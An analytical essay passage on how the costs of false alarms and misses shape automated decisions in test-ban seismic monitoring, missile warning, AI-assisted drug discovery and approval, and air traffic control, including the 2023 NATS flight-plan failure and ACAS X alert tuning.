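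Whether a missed event or a false alarm is worse can depend on the purpose of the search. *Seismic events found by waveform cross correlation* (2021) describes a search for small events around North Korea's test site before and after the tests of 2013 and 2016. According to the paper, missing one event of interest is very serious in test-ban monitoring, but in this search a missed small aftershock matters much less than a false event before the tests, which would have spoiled the comparison.

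NET-VISA uses past earthquakes to give events a higher prior probability in places where earthquakes are common. This raised the worry that it might miss a secret test in a place where they are rare. The developers gave every location some chance of an event, then checked how the system scored North Korea's 2013 test. The total score was 821.5, and the location term had lowered it by only 12.7. That penalty is negligible for a large explosion, but it could matter more for a faint one recorded by three or four stations, which would have a much lower score.

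*NET-VISA in Operational and Test Environments* (2023) reports that the program performed better than Global Association, but some of the events it formed did not meet the centre's criteria for an event. Enforcing those criteria lowered the program's performance.

NET-VISA used to update its model of the network every week from the previous 60 days of reviewed events. *Software Engineering Aspects of Modifying and Enhancing NET-VISA* (Shashkin, Khukhuudei and colleagues, 2025) describes a later version that learns from five to ten years of data and then stays fixed for a year or longer, which should make its event lists more consistent. CTBTO reports that its technical working group approved this version in 2025 as the new starting point for analysts in provisional operations. NET-VISA will therefore supply the main list of events instead of extra candidates, and people will still review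 the events before they enter the bulletin.

Missed events are hardest to count when nobody can confirm that they happened. The US undersecretary Thomas DiNanno has said that China carried out a secret nuclear test at its Lop Nor site on 22 June 2020, but the treaty organisation reported no seismic event that day consistent with a nuclear explosion. Kitov (2026), in *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*, lists three possibilities: the explosion was too weak for the network to detect, the data centre missed it, or it never happened. A country can muffle a test by setting it off inside a large underground cavity, so the lack of a reported event does not prove that there was no test.

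Monitors can detect much weaker signals by comparing them with recordings of earlier events from the same area. *Signal-based Bayesian Seismic Monitoring* puts the possible gain at up to a factor of ten, but notes that the method fails where there are no earlier events to compare. The method is therefore better suited to re-examining a known test site than to finding a new one.

### When a false alarm could start a war

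In test-ban monitoring, analysts have time to check whether an event is false. In missile warning, a related task, there are only minutes to assess an alarm, and acting on a false one could be as catastrophic as missing a real attack. No country has ever launched a nuclear missile attack, so every warning of one has been false.

On 9 November 1979, screens at the US air defence command showed a large Soviet attack because data from a training exercise had entered the live warning system. Fighters and the president's emergency command aircraft took off, though the president was not aboard. Officers checked the satellites and radars directly, found no launches, and dismissed the warning within minutes. In June 1980, a faulty computer chip put false missile counts on the displays, and bomber crews started their engines. The counts kept changing in ways that made no sense, and the sensors again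 showed no launches.

In both cases the computers that processed and displayed the data were at fault, so the sensors could serve as an independent check. On 26 September 1983 the detection itself was wrong when a new Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles, apparently because its sensors registered sunlight reflected from high clouds as rocket exhaust. Ground radar could not have confirmed a launch for several more minutes. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, reasoned that a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles and that the system was too new to trust, so he reported the warning as a false alarm.

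## How much model error can drug discovery absorb?

Petrov had to judge a warning before any other instrument could check it. A drug company that relies on a wrong prediction about a molecule usually has years of further tests that could reveal the mistake, provided that AI is used only in research and development, as Szalay points out in an essay for the OECD. How much error a company can accept therefore depends on how many tests remain and how good they are.

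### From a ranked list to an approved drug

Many projects start with virtual screening, which ranks molecules by how likely they are to act on a target such as a disease protein. Chemists modify the molecules that work in laboratory tests to make them more potent and easier for the body to absorb, then test the best ones in animals for benefit and toxicity.

Trials in people follow. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026) gives typical pass rates from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). About 70% of drugs pass Phase I, a safety trial in 20 to 100 people. About 33% of those pass Phase II, which tests whether the drug seems to work in up to several hundred patients. Of the drugs that reach Phase III, which involves 300 to 3,000 patients, 25% to 30% pass. At these rates, six or seven of every 100 drugs that enter trials pass all three phases.

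At each stage, a false alarm (a candidate that will fail) and a miss (a good candidate that the company drops) have different costs.

| Decision | Cost of a false alarm | Next check on it | Cost of a miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which molecules to make | One synthesis and one test | Laboratory test | Nobody discovers an active molecule |
| Which active molecules to develop | Months of chemistry | Animal studies | The company loses one of several possible drugs |
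| Whether to start human trials | A small trial, and possible harm to volunteers | Phase I | A drug that would have worked stays on the shelf |
| Whether to start Phase III | A trial of up to 3,000 patients | Phase III | The company wastes years of work |
| Whether to approve the drug | Patients take a drug that does not help them | Monitoring after approval | Patients go without a drug that would help |

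A false alarm costs more the longer it goes undetected. For cancer drugs, *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* cites an average of 10.8 years and $670.8 million for the three phases, including the cost of failed programmes. But the checks in the third column catch only false alarms. Companies rarely go back to molecules they have dropped, so a miss is usually permanent.

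Some of the checks are also weak. *Rewiring Drug Research and Development through Human Data-Driven Discovery (HD3)* cites estimates that independent laboratories cannot reproduce 75% to 90% of preclinical results from high-profile journals, and that only about a third of highly cited animal research led to randomised trials in people. A model's false positive can pass an animal test and reach patients.

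### A screen of a million molecules

Suppose a library holds a million molecules, 1,000 of them active, and the laboratory can test 500. If the chemists chose at random, they would find at least one active molecule only about 39% of the time.

Scannell and Bosley (2016), in *When Quality Beats Quantity*, built a simple statistical model of drug research that can show how much a scoring program improves on this. Each candidate has a score and a true value, both normally distributed. The correlation between the two is the score's predictive validity. At a correlation of 1 the scores put the candidates in exactly the right order, and at 0 they are useless. In this example the true value is activity in the laboratory, and the chance that a molecule is active is

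Φ((ρ × y − 3.09) / √(1 − ρ²))

Here y is the molecule's score in standard deviations above the average, ρ is the correlation, and 3.09 is the level that only the top 0.1% of molecules exceed. Φ is the share of a normal distribution below a given value. A molecule with a score of 3.5 has a 3.3% chance of being active if the correlation is 0.4, and a 6.1% chance if it is 0.5. Among the 500 highest-scoring molecules, about 18 are active with the lower correlation and about 33 with the higher one, or hit rates of roughly 4% and 7%.

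About 93% of the molecules the stronger program recommends are inactive, but the program is still useful to a laboratory because it cuts the number of tests needed to find an active molecule from 28 to about 15. Few other uses of AI could tolerate that many false alarms.

The stronger program also leaves 967 of the 1,000 active molecules untested. This does no harm if 33 are enough to start a project, but the laboratory could miss a drug with fewer side effects if the program gives low scores to a whole family of unfamiliar molecules. The laboratory could check by testing some low-scoring molecules, but active ones are so rare that 500 random tests would probably find none.

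### Better predictions or more molecules?

A company that wants to find more active molecules can improve its scores or search a larger library. The next table compares the two options with the same formula, keeping the number of laboratory tests at 500 and the share of active molecules at 0.1%.

| Correlation between score and activity | Active molecules found, library of 1 million | Active molecules found, library of 10 million |
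|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 9 | 13 |
| 0.4 | 18 | 29 |
| 0.5 | 33 | 59 |
| 0.6 | 60 | 111 |

At a correlation of 0.3, a library ten times as large raises the yield from 9 to 13, while improving the correlation to 0.4 raises it to 18. At 0.5, a tenfold larger library and a 0.1 increase in correlation help about equally. Even with a library of 100 million molecules, a program with a correlation of 0.4 would find only about 44 active molecules, fewer than a program with a correlation of 0.6 finds in one million.

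Scannell and Bosley found the same pattern when the true value was success in people, which is much rarer and harder to predict. Over much of the range they studied, a change of 0.1 in the correlation had a larger effect than a tenfold change in the number of candidates and could sometimes offset a hundredfold change. They suggest that most people working in drug discovery would regard a difference of 0.1 as small or impossible to measure. A company could therefore buy a much faster but slightly less accurate screening method and end up with worse drug candidates without knowing why.

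Adding more tests is a poor substitute for using a more accurate one. In one calculation, the top 10% of candidates would succeed and each test passes the 10% it ranks highest. A single test with a correlation of 0.9 needs 14 candidates for each success. Two tests need 33 candidates if all the correlations are 0.7, and three tests need 70 if they are all 0.6. A second test can even make the choices worse if it closely matches the first but correlates poorly with results in patients.

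Scannell and Bosley wanted to explain why the inflation-adjusted cost of developing a new drug rose nearly a hundredfold between 1950 and 2010, even though DNA sequencing, chemistry and screening became vastly more efficient. They suggest that the most predictive experiments led to good treatments and were then no longer needed, so researchers moved to diseases for which only poor experiments exist. This hypothesis is hard to test because nobody can give thousands of failed drug candidates to people to see which would have worked. Scannell and Bosley concede that estimates of predictive validity are therefore educated guesses. Their basic result seems more secure than their historical explanation, since it held up fairly well when they replaced the normal distribution with others.

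Ten years later, the argument is about AI. In *AI in Drug R&D*, Shaywitz (2026) describes a paper he wrote with Andreas Bender, Scannell and others, which found that improving clinical success, especially around Phase II, has a larger effect than equivalent improvements elsewhere. Much AI work, however, is on finding molecules that bind to a target, where data are plentiful. Shaywitz also quotes Daphne Koller, who runs the AI drug company insitro and fears that applying AI to poorly understood biology may mostly produce failures faster.

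Some investors are more hopeful. Robert Nelsen of Arch Venture Partners says in *AI is not yet driving drug development* (Primack and Rychlewski, 2026) that more cellular and population data, and eventually quantum computing, will fundamentally disrupt the industry. Whether he is right depends on what the data measure. If a cell experiment has little to do with the disease, a million more results from it will barely change the correlation with patient outcomes. Data from patients, or from experiments that researchers have checked against patients, could raise it.

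Shaywitz warns anyone choosing between two models with nearly the same overall performance that one may be better at finding the few molecules worth developing and the other at rejecting those with serious faults. In the screen above, only the accuracy of the 500 highest scores affects the result.

### Impurities that could cause cancer

Software also helps companies decide whether impurities in a medicine are safe, and there the tolerance for error is much lower. Making a drug leaves traces of other chemicals, some of which may be mutagenic, meaning they damage DNA and could cause cancer. If the software classes a mutagenic impurity as harmless, clinical trials are unlikely to catch the error, because a trial of 3,000 people over a few years cannot detect a small increase in cancers that appear decades later.

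The international guideline ICH M7, which drug regulators in Europe, the United States and elsewhere use, limits a mutagenic impurity to 1.5 micrograms a day when patients take the drug for life. Outsourcing-Pharma's *ICH Draft Guidance Aims to Help Stamp Out Drug Impurities* (2013) reported that the aim for marketed drugs is to add no more than one cancer per 100,000 people. European Pharmaceutical Review's *ICH M7 Mutagenic impurities* lists higher limits for shorter treatment: 10 micrograms a day for up to ten years, 20 for up to a year and 120 for up to a month. The lifetime and ten-year limits allow similar total doses, about 38 milligrams over seventy years and about 37 over ten. The limits for shorter treatments allow much less in total.

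For impurities in amounts up to 1 milligram a day, the European Medicines Agency's *ICH M7(R2) questions and answers* accepts a computer prediction as the first evaluation, so companies do not have to test every impurity in the laboratory. The guideline calls for two kinds of program, one that applies rules written by experts and one that learns statistical patterns from past test results. If neither finds a suspicious structure, the company can treat the impurity as non-mutagenic, usually after an expert has reviewed the predictions. If either does, the company can run a test on bacteria or keep the impurity below the limit. A bacterial test result takes precedence over the software's prediction.

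Both programs must clear an impurity, so a warning from either is enough to flag it, just as a single channel can trip some reactor protection systems. If each program misses 20% of mutagenic impurities and their errors are independent, together they miss only 4%. In practice they miss more, because both rely on much the same published chemistry. Requiring both to clear an impurity also produces more false alarms, but a false alarm leads only to a bacterial test or some extra purification.

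*Use of in silico systems and expert knowledge for structure-based assessment* describes surveys of American and European companies that measured how often a "non-mutagenic" prediction was right. With one main program, usually rule-based, these predictions were right at least 78% of the time at every company. Adding an expert review, a second program or both often raised this above 90%.

Those percentages are hard to interpret without the base rate. If 20% of a company's impurities were mutagenic, a program that classified every impurity as harmless would be right 80% of the time. The share of mutagenic impurities that a program detects is more informative. IntuitionLabs' *ICH M7 a guide to mutagenic impurity assessment software* cites a study in which two programs, VEGA and TEST, had a balanced accuracy of about 66%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of mutagenic impurities detected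 and the share of harmless ones cleared. If the programs cleared 90% of the harmless impurities, they detected only about 42% of the mutagenic ones.

If a program misses a mutagenic impurity that a patient takes at 1 milligram a day, the dose is 667 times the lifetime limit. If cancer risk rises in proportion to dose, the added risk would be about 1 in 150 instead of 1 in 100,000. That is close to a worst case, because many impurities occur in far smaller amounts and many mutagens are less potent than the limit assumes. Still, this possible harm explains why regulators wanted a second program and an expert, while a laboratory screening for active molecules can use one program that is wrong 93% of the time.

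### How often should regulators approve a drug that does not work?

At the end of the process, a false alarm is the approval of an ineffective drug and a miss is the rejection of an effective one. By convention, trials allow at most a 2.5% chance that an ineffective drug appears to work, whatever the disease. In *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) instead looked for the false-alarm rate that minimises the expected harm from both errors. They based the relative harms on US data on the burden of each disease.

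In the working-paper version, the best false-approval rate was 27.9% for pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients and had no effective treatment, and 1.2% for the less deadly prostate cancer. A patient who will soon die without treatment loses little by trying a drug that does nothing, but a great deal if the regulator rejects one that works.

A simplified trial shows how strong a preference each rate implies. Suppose the drug has an even chance of working, and that at the 2.5% level the trial would approve 90% of effective drugs. Let K be how many times worse it is to approve an ineffective drug than to reject an effective one. The expected harm is lowest when the cut-off for approval, measured in standard errors, is

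z = δ / 2 + ln(K) / δ

where δ is the average result for an effective drug, here 3.24. Solving for K gives the weighting behind each rate.

| False-approval rate | Effective drugs rejected | Weighting that makes this rate the best |
|---|---|---|
| 27.9% | 0.4% | Rejecting an effective drug is 29 times as bad |
| 2.5% | 10% | Approving an ineffective drug is 3 times as bad |
| 1.2% | 16% | Approving an ineffective drug is 8 times as bad |

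Isakov and colleagues also adjusted the size of the trial to the disease, so their weightings differ from these. Either way, applying the conventional 2.5% limit to every trial means treating very different diseases as if the harms were in the same proportion.

One objection to a 27.9% limit is that it could lead to the approval of many ineffective drugs. If only 30% of the drugs entering such trials worked, about 40% of those approved would be ineffective, compared with about 6% under the 2.5% limit. Doctors would struggle to tell which new drugs to prescribe, and patients might take an ineffective one instead of joining a trial of something better. A regulator could reduce the damage by requiring further trials after approval, but companies already selling a drug would have less reason to finish them quickly.

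Critics also object that the prior probability that a drug works is a subjective belief. *Considering some anti-Bayesian arguments in the context of FDA draft guidance* (2026) replies that the FDA treats the prior as information from before the study, and that conventional trials already use such information to decide how many patients to enrol. This is a reasonable defence of using a prior, but a company with a drug to sell should not choose the prior alone.

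The harm weights are harder to defend, because national statistics on death and disability don't measure how much risk a particular patient would accept. Lo said patients with terminal illnesses and no existing therapy might find a higher chance of a false positive "a perfectly acceptable trade", according to Outsourcing-Pharma's *Clinical trial study design* (2017), which covered his team's application of the method to ten cancer trials. Some patients surely would, but others would not want to spend their last months suffering side effects from a drug that does nothing. *Patient-Centered Clinical Trial Design for Heart Failure Devices via Bayesian Decision Analysis* (Chaudhuri, Adamson and colleagues, 2023) later extended the approach to medical devices.

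### How AI-selected drugs have fared in trials

The best-known count of clinical results, *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (Jayatunga et al., 2024), found a Phase I success rate of 80% to 90% in the pipelines of companies founded around AI. *The Omics-Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost-Effective Precision Medicine* gives that study's counts as 21 successes among 24 drugs in Phase I and 4 among 10 in Phase II.

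Because the samples are so small, the 95% confidence intervals are wide, running from 68% to 97% for Phase I and from 12% to 74% for Phase II. The Phase I result is well above the historical range of 40% to 65% that several reviews quote, but closer to the FDA's figure of 70%. A group of 24 ordinary drugs with a 70% pass rate would do at least as well about 4% of the time. The Phase II result is compatible with AI having doubled the usual success rate or cut it by more than half.

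If the difference between the phases is real, it fits Scannell and Bosley's model. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* explains that Phase I mostly tests properties of the molecule, such as its safety and how the body processes it, for which companies have plenty of data. Phase II tests whether acting on the target helps patients. The difference could also have a less flattering explanation, since Bender and colleagues note that most AI-derived drugs address well-established biology and chemistry, which makes safety problems less likely.

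The sample has since grown, mostly in the early phases. IntuitionLabs' *AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials 2026* (2026) cites a conference paper by Haque and Sai-Palm, *Clinical-stage AI-enabled therapeutic assets*, which counted 117 AI-enabled drugs that had entered human trials. Sixty had completed Phase I and eight Phase II.

Several drugs failed where the model's link to patients was weakest. Verge Genomics used AI to find a drug for ALS, a fatal nerve disease. *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* (Bilodeau, 2026) lists it among the field's setbacks because it never got beyond an early trial. IntuitionLabs adds that a blood protein that should have fallen during treatment rose instead. Recursion's drug for a disorder of blood vessels in the brain was safe, but Fortune's *The AI drug breakthrough is taking a long time to arrive* (2025) describes little evidence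 that it worked. In the Phase II trial, lesions shrank in 50% of patients on the high dose and 28% of those on placebo. Recursion dropped the drug in May 2025. Only further testing could show whether the drug was a false alarm or an effective treatment that Recursion abandoned.

Errors about safety can kill patients even in a small trial. Schrödinger, which designs drugs with physics-based software, stopped developing its cancer drug SGR-2921 in August 2025 after two treatment-related deaths in Phase I. Conventional cancer drugs also cause deaths in early trials, so these may not have resulted from a software error. But the animal studies and laboratory tests meant to detect such dangers did not prevent the deaths.

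The most encouraging result so far is for rentosertib, a drug for a lung-scarring disease. Insilico Medicine says its AI found the target and designed the molecule. *Redefining drug discovery* describes a Phase IIa trial with 71 patients at 21 sites in China. Over 12 weeks, the amount of air that patients could forcibly breathe out rose by an average of 98.4 millilitres in the highest-dose group and fell by an average of 20.3 millilitres in the placebo group. In a trial that small and short, chance could have a large effect on the results. Insilico has started a Phase III trial of about 320 patients over 52 weeks. IntuitionLabs (2026) reports that the first patient received a dose on 9 September 2026, so the full results cannot arrive before late 2027.

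As of November 2026, no AI-discovered drug had full FDA approval, according to AIAIAI.FYI. The first may be Takeda's psoriasis drug zasocitinib, on which the FDA is due to decide in early 2027. IntuitionLabs' *AI drug discovery FDA approvals* reports that it beat an approved rival in a Phase III trial in June 2026. Its developers used physics-based simulation and some machine learning to design a molecule for a target that other researchers had already validated. Approval would therefore be good evidence that software can help design a molecule, but weak evidence that AI can choose a target. Rentosertib's trial will be a better test of whether AI can choose one.

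## What do errors and shutdowns cost in air traffic control?

A controller may have ten minutes to discover that a forecast was wrong, whereas Insilico will wait more than a year to learn whether its AI chose the right target. Two airliners flying towards each other, each at 450 knots, get 15 nautical miles closer every minute. Controllers of high-level traffic normally keep aircraft at least 5 nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically. If these two airliners came within 5 nautical miles of each other at the same height, they would meet 20 seconds later.

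### Four chances to prevent a collision

Several layers of protection work at different distances from a possible collision. The times below are typical values.

| Layer | Time before the aircraft would meet | What happens | Cost of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic planning | Hours | Planners delay or reroute flights before an area gets too busy | Delay and extra fuel |
| Controller | 5 to 20 minutes | The controller turns an aircraft or changes its level | A slightly longer route |
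| Ground conflict alert | Up to about 2 minutes | Software warns the controller, who radios the pilots | A distraction, perhaps a needless turn |
| Airborne collision avoidance | 15 to 48 seconds | Equipment on board warns the pilots, then tells them to climb or descend | A sudden manoeuvre that may disturb other traffic |

The last layer is aircraft equipment and not part of air traffic control, but it affects how much harm a controller's mistake can do.

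Problems caught early can be corrected with a small turn. An aircraft flying at 450 knots must turn about 2 degrees to move 5 miles to one side in 20 minutes, 8 degrees to do so in five minutes and 42 degrees to do so in one minute. But early forecasts are less accurate. Suppose a tool predicts that two aircraft will pass 8 miles apart. If its standard error is 4 miles at 20 minutes, the chance that they will pass within 5 miles of each other is about 23%. If the error has fallen to 1 mile at five minutes, the chance is about 0.1%. A controller who turned an aircraft at 20 minutes would usually have done so unnecessarily, though with little disruption to the flight.

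With 25 seconds left, pilots who take five seconds to react and then climb at 1,500 feet a minute gain nearly 500 feet. If the other aircraft descends at the same rate, the two pass more than 900 feet apart. This works only if one crew climbs and the other descends, so the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) on most airliners coordinates its instructions between the two aircraft, as Aerospace America explains.

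The layers can also fail together. On 1 July 2002 a Russian airliner and a cargo jet collided over Überlingen in Germany, killing 71 people. One controller was covering two workstations, and maintenance work had disabled the visual conflict alert. The controller told the Russian crew to descend, and seconds later their TCAS issued a climb instruction. The Russian crew followed the controller and the cargo crew followed their own TCAS, so both aircraft descended.

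TCAS is also designed not to issue climb or descend instructions near the ground, where an instruction to descend could cause a crash. On 29 January 2025, an army helicopter and a regional jet collided at about 300 feet near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. The jet's crew heard a traffic warning about 20 seconds before the collision, but the jet was too low for TCAS to issue instructions to climb or descend.

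### Why the system cannot simply stop

An airliner has to keep flying until it lands, and it has limited fuel, whereas a reactor can be shut down and a laboratory can pause work on a molecule. If an AI controller stopped giving instructions with 20 aircraft in its airspace, all 20 would continue on their last cleared routes.

*Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) describes how UK trainees learn to give instructions that keep aircraft safely apart even if no further instruction follows. For example, a trainee clears an aircraft to climb to 1,000 feet below crossing traffic, instead of clearing it to climb higher and planning to stop it later. An AI system that worked this way could hand over to a person more safely, but it would gain only minutes, because each aircraft eventually needs to descend, avoid a storm or enter another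 controller's airspace.

Air traffic services can stop only gradually, by holding aircraft on the ground while controllers look after those already flying. The UK did this in August 2023.

### The failure of 28 August 2023

The UK Civil Aviation Authority's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc’s Flight Planning System Failure* (2024) traces the failure to a single Los Angeles to Paris flight plan that met every international standard. NATS, which controls most UK airspace, used conventional software, with no machine learning, to find the UK part of each route and pass it to controllers.

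A route is a list of named positions called waypoints. EUROCONTROL had added waypoints to the plan before sending it on, as it normally does. The NATS software found where the flight would enter UK airspace and then searched for the exit. It rejected the first two candidates because they were not in the airline's original plan. The third was Deauville in northern France, whose code is DVL. The software accepted it because the original plan contained DVL, but there the code meant Devil's Lake in North Dakota. The software therefore calculated that the flight would leave UK airspace long before entering it.

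That was impossible, and a check in the software caught it. The main system then disconnected itself, as designed, to keep corrupt data from reaching controllers. The backup took over, received the same plan, ran the same software and disconnected too. The whole sequence took about 20 seconds and ended at 08:32 on a public holiday. The software had processed more than 15 million plans without encountering this combination of circumstances.

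Staff now had to enter flight plans by hand at seven terminals and could manage about 60 an hour, compared with 700 to 800 in a typical busy hour. Controllers still had up to four hours of stored flight data, but it was becoming less accurate as aircraft changed speed, route or level. Staff therefore concentrated on updating the data on flights already in the air, and EUROCONTROL limited departures to 360 flights an hour from 11:00. NATS had cut the limit to 30 by 13:00.

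The repair took hours because the message system that fed the software kept the faulty plan at the front of its queue. Whenever engineers restored the connection, the message system resent the plan and the software disconnected again. The specialist engineer on call was at home and took an hour and a half to reach the site. NATS contacted the software's supplier more than four hours after the failure, and the supplier found the solution in about 30 minutes. Automatic processing resumed at 14:27, and the last restrictions ended at 18:03.

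### What the shutdown cost

Nobody reported a safety incident caused directly by the failure, but it disrupted travel for more than 700,000 passengers. About 300,000 had their flights cancelled, about 95,000 had delays of over three hours, and at least 300,000 had shorter delays. The review panel put the total cost at £75 million to £100 million, of which airlines bore about £65 million.

By a rough calculation, a shutdown at that price was worthwhile only if continuing would have had a 7.5% to 10% chance of causing a mid-air collision, counting a collision as a loss of £1 billion. If the loss were £10 billion, the chance would still have to be about 1%. With controllers, conflict alerts and TCAS all working, one nonsensical flight plan surely posed a much smaller risk than that.

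The software could also have abstained with far less disruption by setting aside the one plan it could not process and continuing with the rest. At a rate of sixty plans an hour across seven terminals, handling that plan would have taken one person about seven minutes. NATS later discovered that the original 2018 version of the software would have done this. The supplier rewrote the software in 2021 and left out the check that would have sent the plan to staff. The Civil Aviation Authority had not audited that change because it seemed unlikely to create significant safety risks.

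The panel heard NATS defend the full shutdown at length but concluded that the design should have isolated the plan. NATS argued that the software could not tell whether the problem affected one plan or many. The supplier, Frequentis Comsoft, told the panel that setting a plan aside might also corrupt later updates to the same flight, because a message would be lost. NATS's point is a real difficulty, since a string of nonsensical results could mean that the whole data feed is corrupt. But a designer could deal with it by setting aside isolated failures and stopping everything only after several in quick succession.

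The backup did not help because it protected mainly against hardware faults. The two computers shared every software error, as do the four copies of one neural network in a reactor protection system. NATS uses different software in its backups for radio and radar, but told the panel that expense was the main obstacle to doing so elsewhere.

Keeping enough staff to replace most of the automatic processing would also be expensive. NATS estimated that about 200 extra people could provide 80% of the software's capacity for £10.75 million a year. Even if the extra staff prevented all the losses from a failure, they would be worth the money only if such a failure happened at least once every seven to nine years. NATS added that entering so much data manually would introduce more errors, and the panel agreed that the expense was unjustified.

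Among its 34 recommendations, the panel said NATS should review how it checks suppliers' software, which systems have different software in their backups, and how quickly skilled engineers can reach a fault. It also said NATS should warn airlines and airports earlier, since NATS held its first conference call with them more than three hours after the failure. The panel wanted the regulator to consider lost capacity as well as safety when choosing which systems to audit.

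The panel recommended stronger incentives for NATS, which faced a penalty of about £1.8 million, or roughly 2% of the total cost. An operator that bears so little of the cost of stopping has a weak financial reason to make stops rare or short. NATS objected that larger liabilities might discourage it from restricting traffic when safety required it. The panel disagreed because the law, the company's licence and its culture all put safety first. Penalising slow recovery instead of the decision to restrict traffic might meet part of NATS's objection.

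On 13 November 2026 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) stopped departures nationwide for nearly five hours. Airlines cancelled flights for an estimated 1.5 million passengers, according to the Jerusalem Post's *US lawmakers raise alarm at national use of FAA AI aviation tool*. Sources told CBS News that an update to the network connecting the air traffic control system had led to a reboot, a crash and the outage (*FAA lifts nationwide ground stop that disrupted thousands of flights*, 2026).

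### Putting a price on an alert

The designers of the 2023 software had not compared the consequences of stopping with those of continuing. The developers of ACAS X, the planned successor to TCAS, based their design on that kind of comparison.

TCAS follows rules that engineers wrote and adjusted by hand over many years. *Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X) Overview* (Castle, 2014) acknowledges that TCAS, though very successful, also alerts during many normal, safe operations. If these alerts are too frequent, pilots and controllers may stop trusting them.

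For ACAS X, developers assign a cost to each undesirable event. The largest is for a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. Alerts have a much smaller cost, and so do reversals, in which the system tells pilots to climb and then changes the instruction to descend. A computer then finds the instructions with the lowest expected total cost:

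Q(s, a) = C(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) × min Q(s′, a′)

Here s is the current situation, including the height difference, the climb rates, the time left and any instruction already given. The action a is an instruction or silence, C is its immediate cost, and P is the probability that the action leads to situation s′ one second later. The last term is the cost of the best action a′ available then. The computer starts at the moment when the aircraft are closest, when a near collision either has or has not happened, and works backwards second by second. It stores the results in a table that the equipment uses in flight. According to the fact sheet *Airborne Collision Avoidance System X*, the probabilities also allow for sensor errors and for pilots who do not respond.

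A simplified example shows how this determines when to alert. Suppose a near collision carries a penalty of 1 and an alert a penalty of 0.01. With 40 seconds left, an alert would reduce the chance of a near collision to 0.1%. Waiting ten seconds would leave a 0.2% chance, but only a 20% chance of needing an alert, so waiting has the lower expected penalty. With 20 seconds left and the aircraft still converging, an alert would leave a 1% chance of a near collision. Waiting would leave an 8% chance, with a 90% chance of needing an alert anyway, so alerting immediately has the lower expected penalty.

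| Time left | Expected cost of alerting now | Expected cost of waiting ten seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 40 seconds | 0.01 + 0.001 = 0.011 | 0.2 × 0.01 + 0.002 = **0.004** |
| 20 seconds | 0.01 + 0.01 = **0.020** | 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.08 = 0.089 |

The system should stay silent at 40 seconds and alert at 20. If the penalty for an alert were only 0.001, alerting at 40 seconds would carry a penalty of 0.0020 and waiting 0.0022, so the system would alert at once. Four out of five of those alerts would be unnecessary. Lowering the penalty for an alert therefore improves safety a little but causes many more false alarms.

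Setting the penalty for reversing an instruction involves a similar choice. If the penalty is too low, a small sensor error may lead the system to give pilots contradictory instructions. If it is too high, the system may keep telling one crew to descend when the other aircraft is descending too, as happened over Überlingen.

According to the Flight Safety Foundation, computer simulations suggested that ACAS X would likely be 10 to 20 times better than TCAS at avoiding near collisions. In simulations with recorded radar data, it also performed significantly better operationally. A system can improve safety while issuing fewer alerts because many TCAS alerts concern aircraft that would have passed safely anyway. However, simulated gains depend on how closely the simulated pilots and encounters resemble real ones.

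In practice, the costs assigned to alerts and near collisions are partly settings that engineers adjust until the system behaves acceptably, not careful estimates of how much each event matters to society. Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson explain in *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System* that the developers first optimised the system for safety and fewer alerts, then tuned it for operational performance. The costs still have an advantage over hand-written rules, because anyone who thinks the system alerts too often can see which number to dispute.

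### What AI does in air traffic control today

The largest recent deployment of AI is in planning, where there is the most time to correct a mistake. On 21 September 2026, the FAA began using a tool called SMART for flights at Washington's three main airports, under a 12-year, $875 million contract with the company Air Space Intelligence. SMART combines 200 streams of data, such as weather, flight paths and controller staffing, to predict where there will be too much traffic. Its recommendations pass from specialists in Washington to the national command centre and then to local managers, who decide whether to act on them (Pope, 2026, *FAA expands SMART air traffic tool*). Controllers remain responsible for keeping aircraft apart.

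On 10 November the FAA announced that it was extending SMART to the airspace of all 22 US en route centres. It said the tool had helped to reroute 180 flights, saving each an average of 10 minutes and nearly 80 gallons of fuel. That is fewer than four flights a day over seven weeks, and a total saving of about 30 hours of flying or waiting. These figures measure benefits, but do not show how often SMART wrongly predicted congestion or failed to predict it. The savings presumably depend on an estimate of how late each flight would have been without rerouting.

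Two dozen members of Congress wrote to the FAA on 24 November that they had seen no substantive evidence that it had properly validated SMART, and asked what would happen if the tool failed. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy has called SMART essentially "dumb AI" and stressed that controllers are in charge, according to The Jerusalem Post. That is a good answer to the fear that SMART could directly cause a collision, but a weaker one to concerns about delays, because a mistake that once affected flights around Washington could now delay traffic across the country. Critics quoted in *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace* (Rose, 2026) doubt that the tool will solve the bigger problems of US air traffic control.

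AI for directing aircraft is still mostly at the trial stage. Controllers already use tools that predict flight paths and point out possible conflicts, but Carvell and colleagues found none in operation that makes the controller's decisions. They consider EUROCONTROL's prototype, ARGOS, the closest to doing so, and it relies on hand-designed methods instead of the latest AI.

At a climb rate of 1,000 feet a minute, the average timing errors in the UK study of adaptive climb forecasts correspond to altitude errors of about 1,600 feet for a single forecast from the standard model, 210 feet when that model restarts at each new altitude, and 90 feet for the adaptive method. The first exceeds the 1,000 feet that controllers must keep between aircraft, and the other two are well below it. A controller would also need to know the worst errors, since one very slow climb can cause a conflict even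 when the average error is small.

Project Bluebird, a partnership between NATS, the Alan Turing Institute and the University of Exeter, is testing AI agents that issue the instructions themselves. The agents take an adapted version of the exam for new UK trainees in the simulator that Pepper and colleagues built. Each agent controls traffic in three unseen half-hour exercises while an instructor writes a report, and a certified assessor decides whether the agent's safety, controlling, planning and coordination are satisfactory. The exam has no fixed pass mark. A few small mistakes may be acceptable, but an agent can fail for a repeated flaw in technique even if no aircraft came too close to another.

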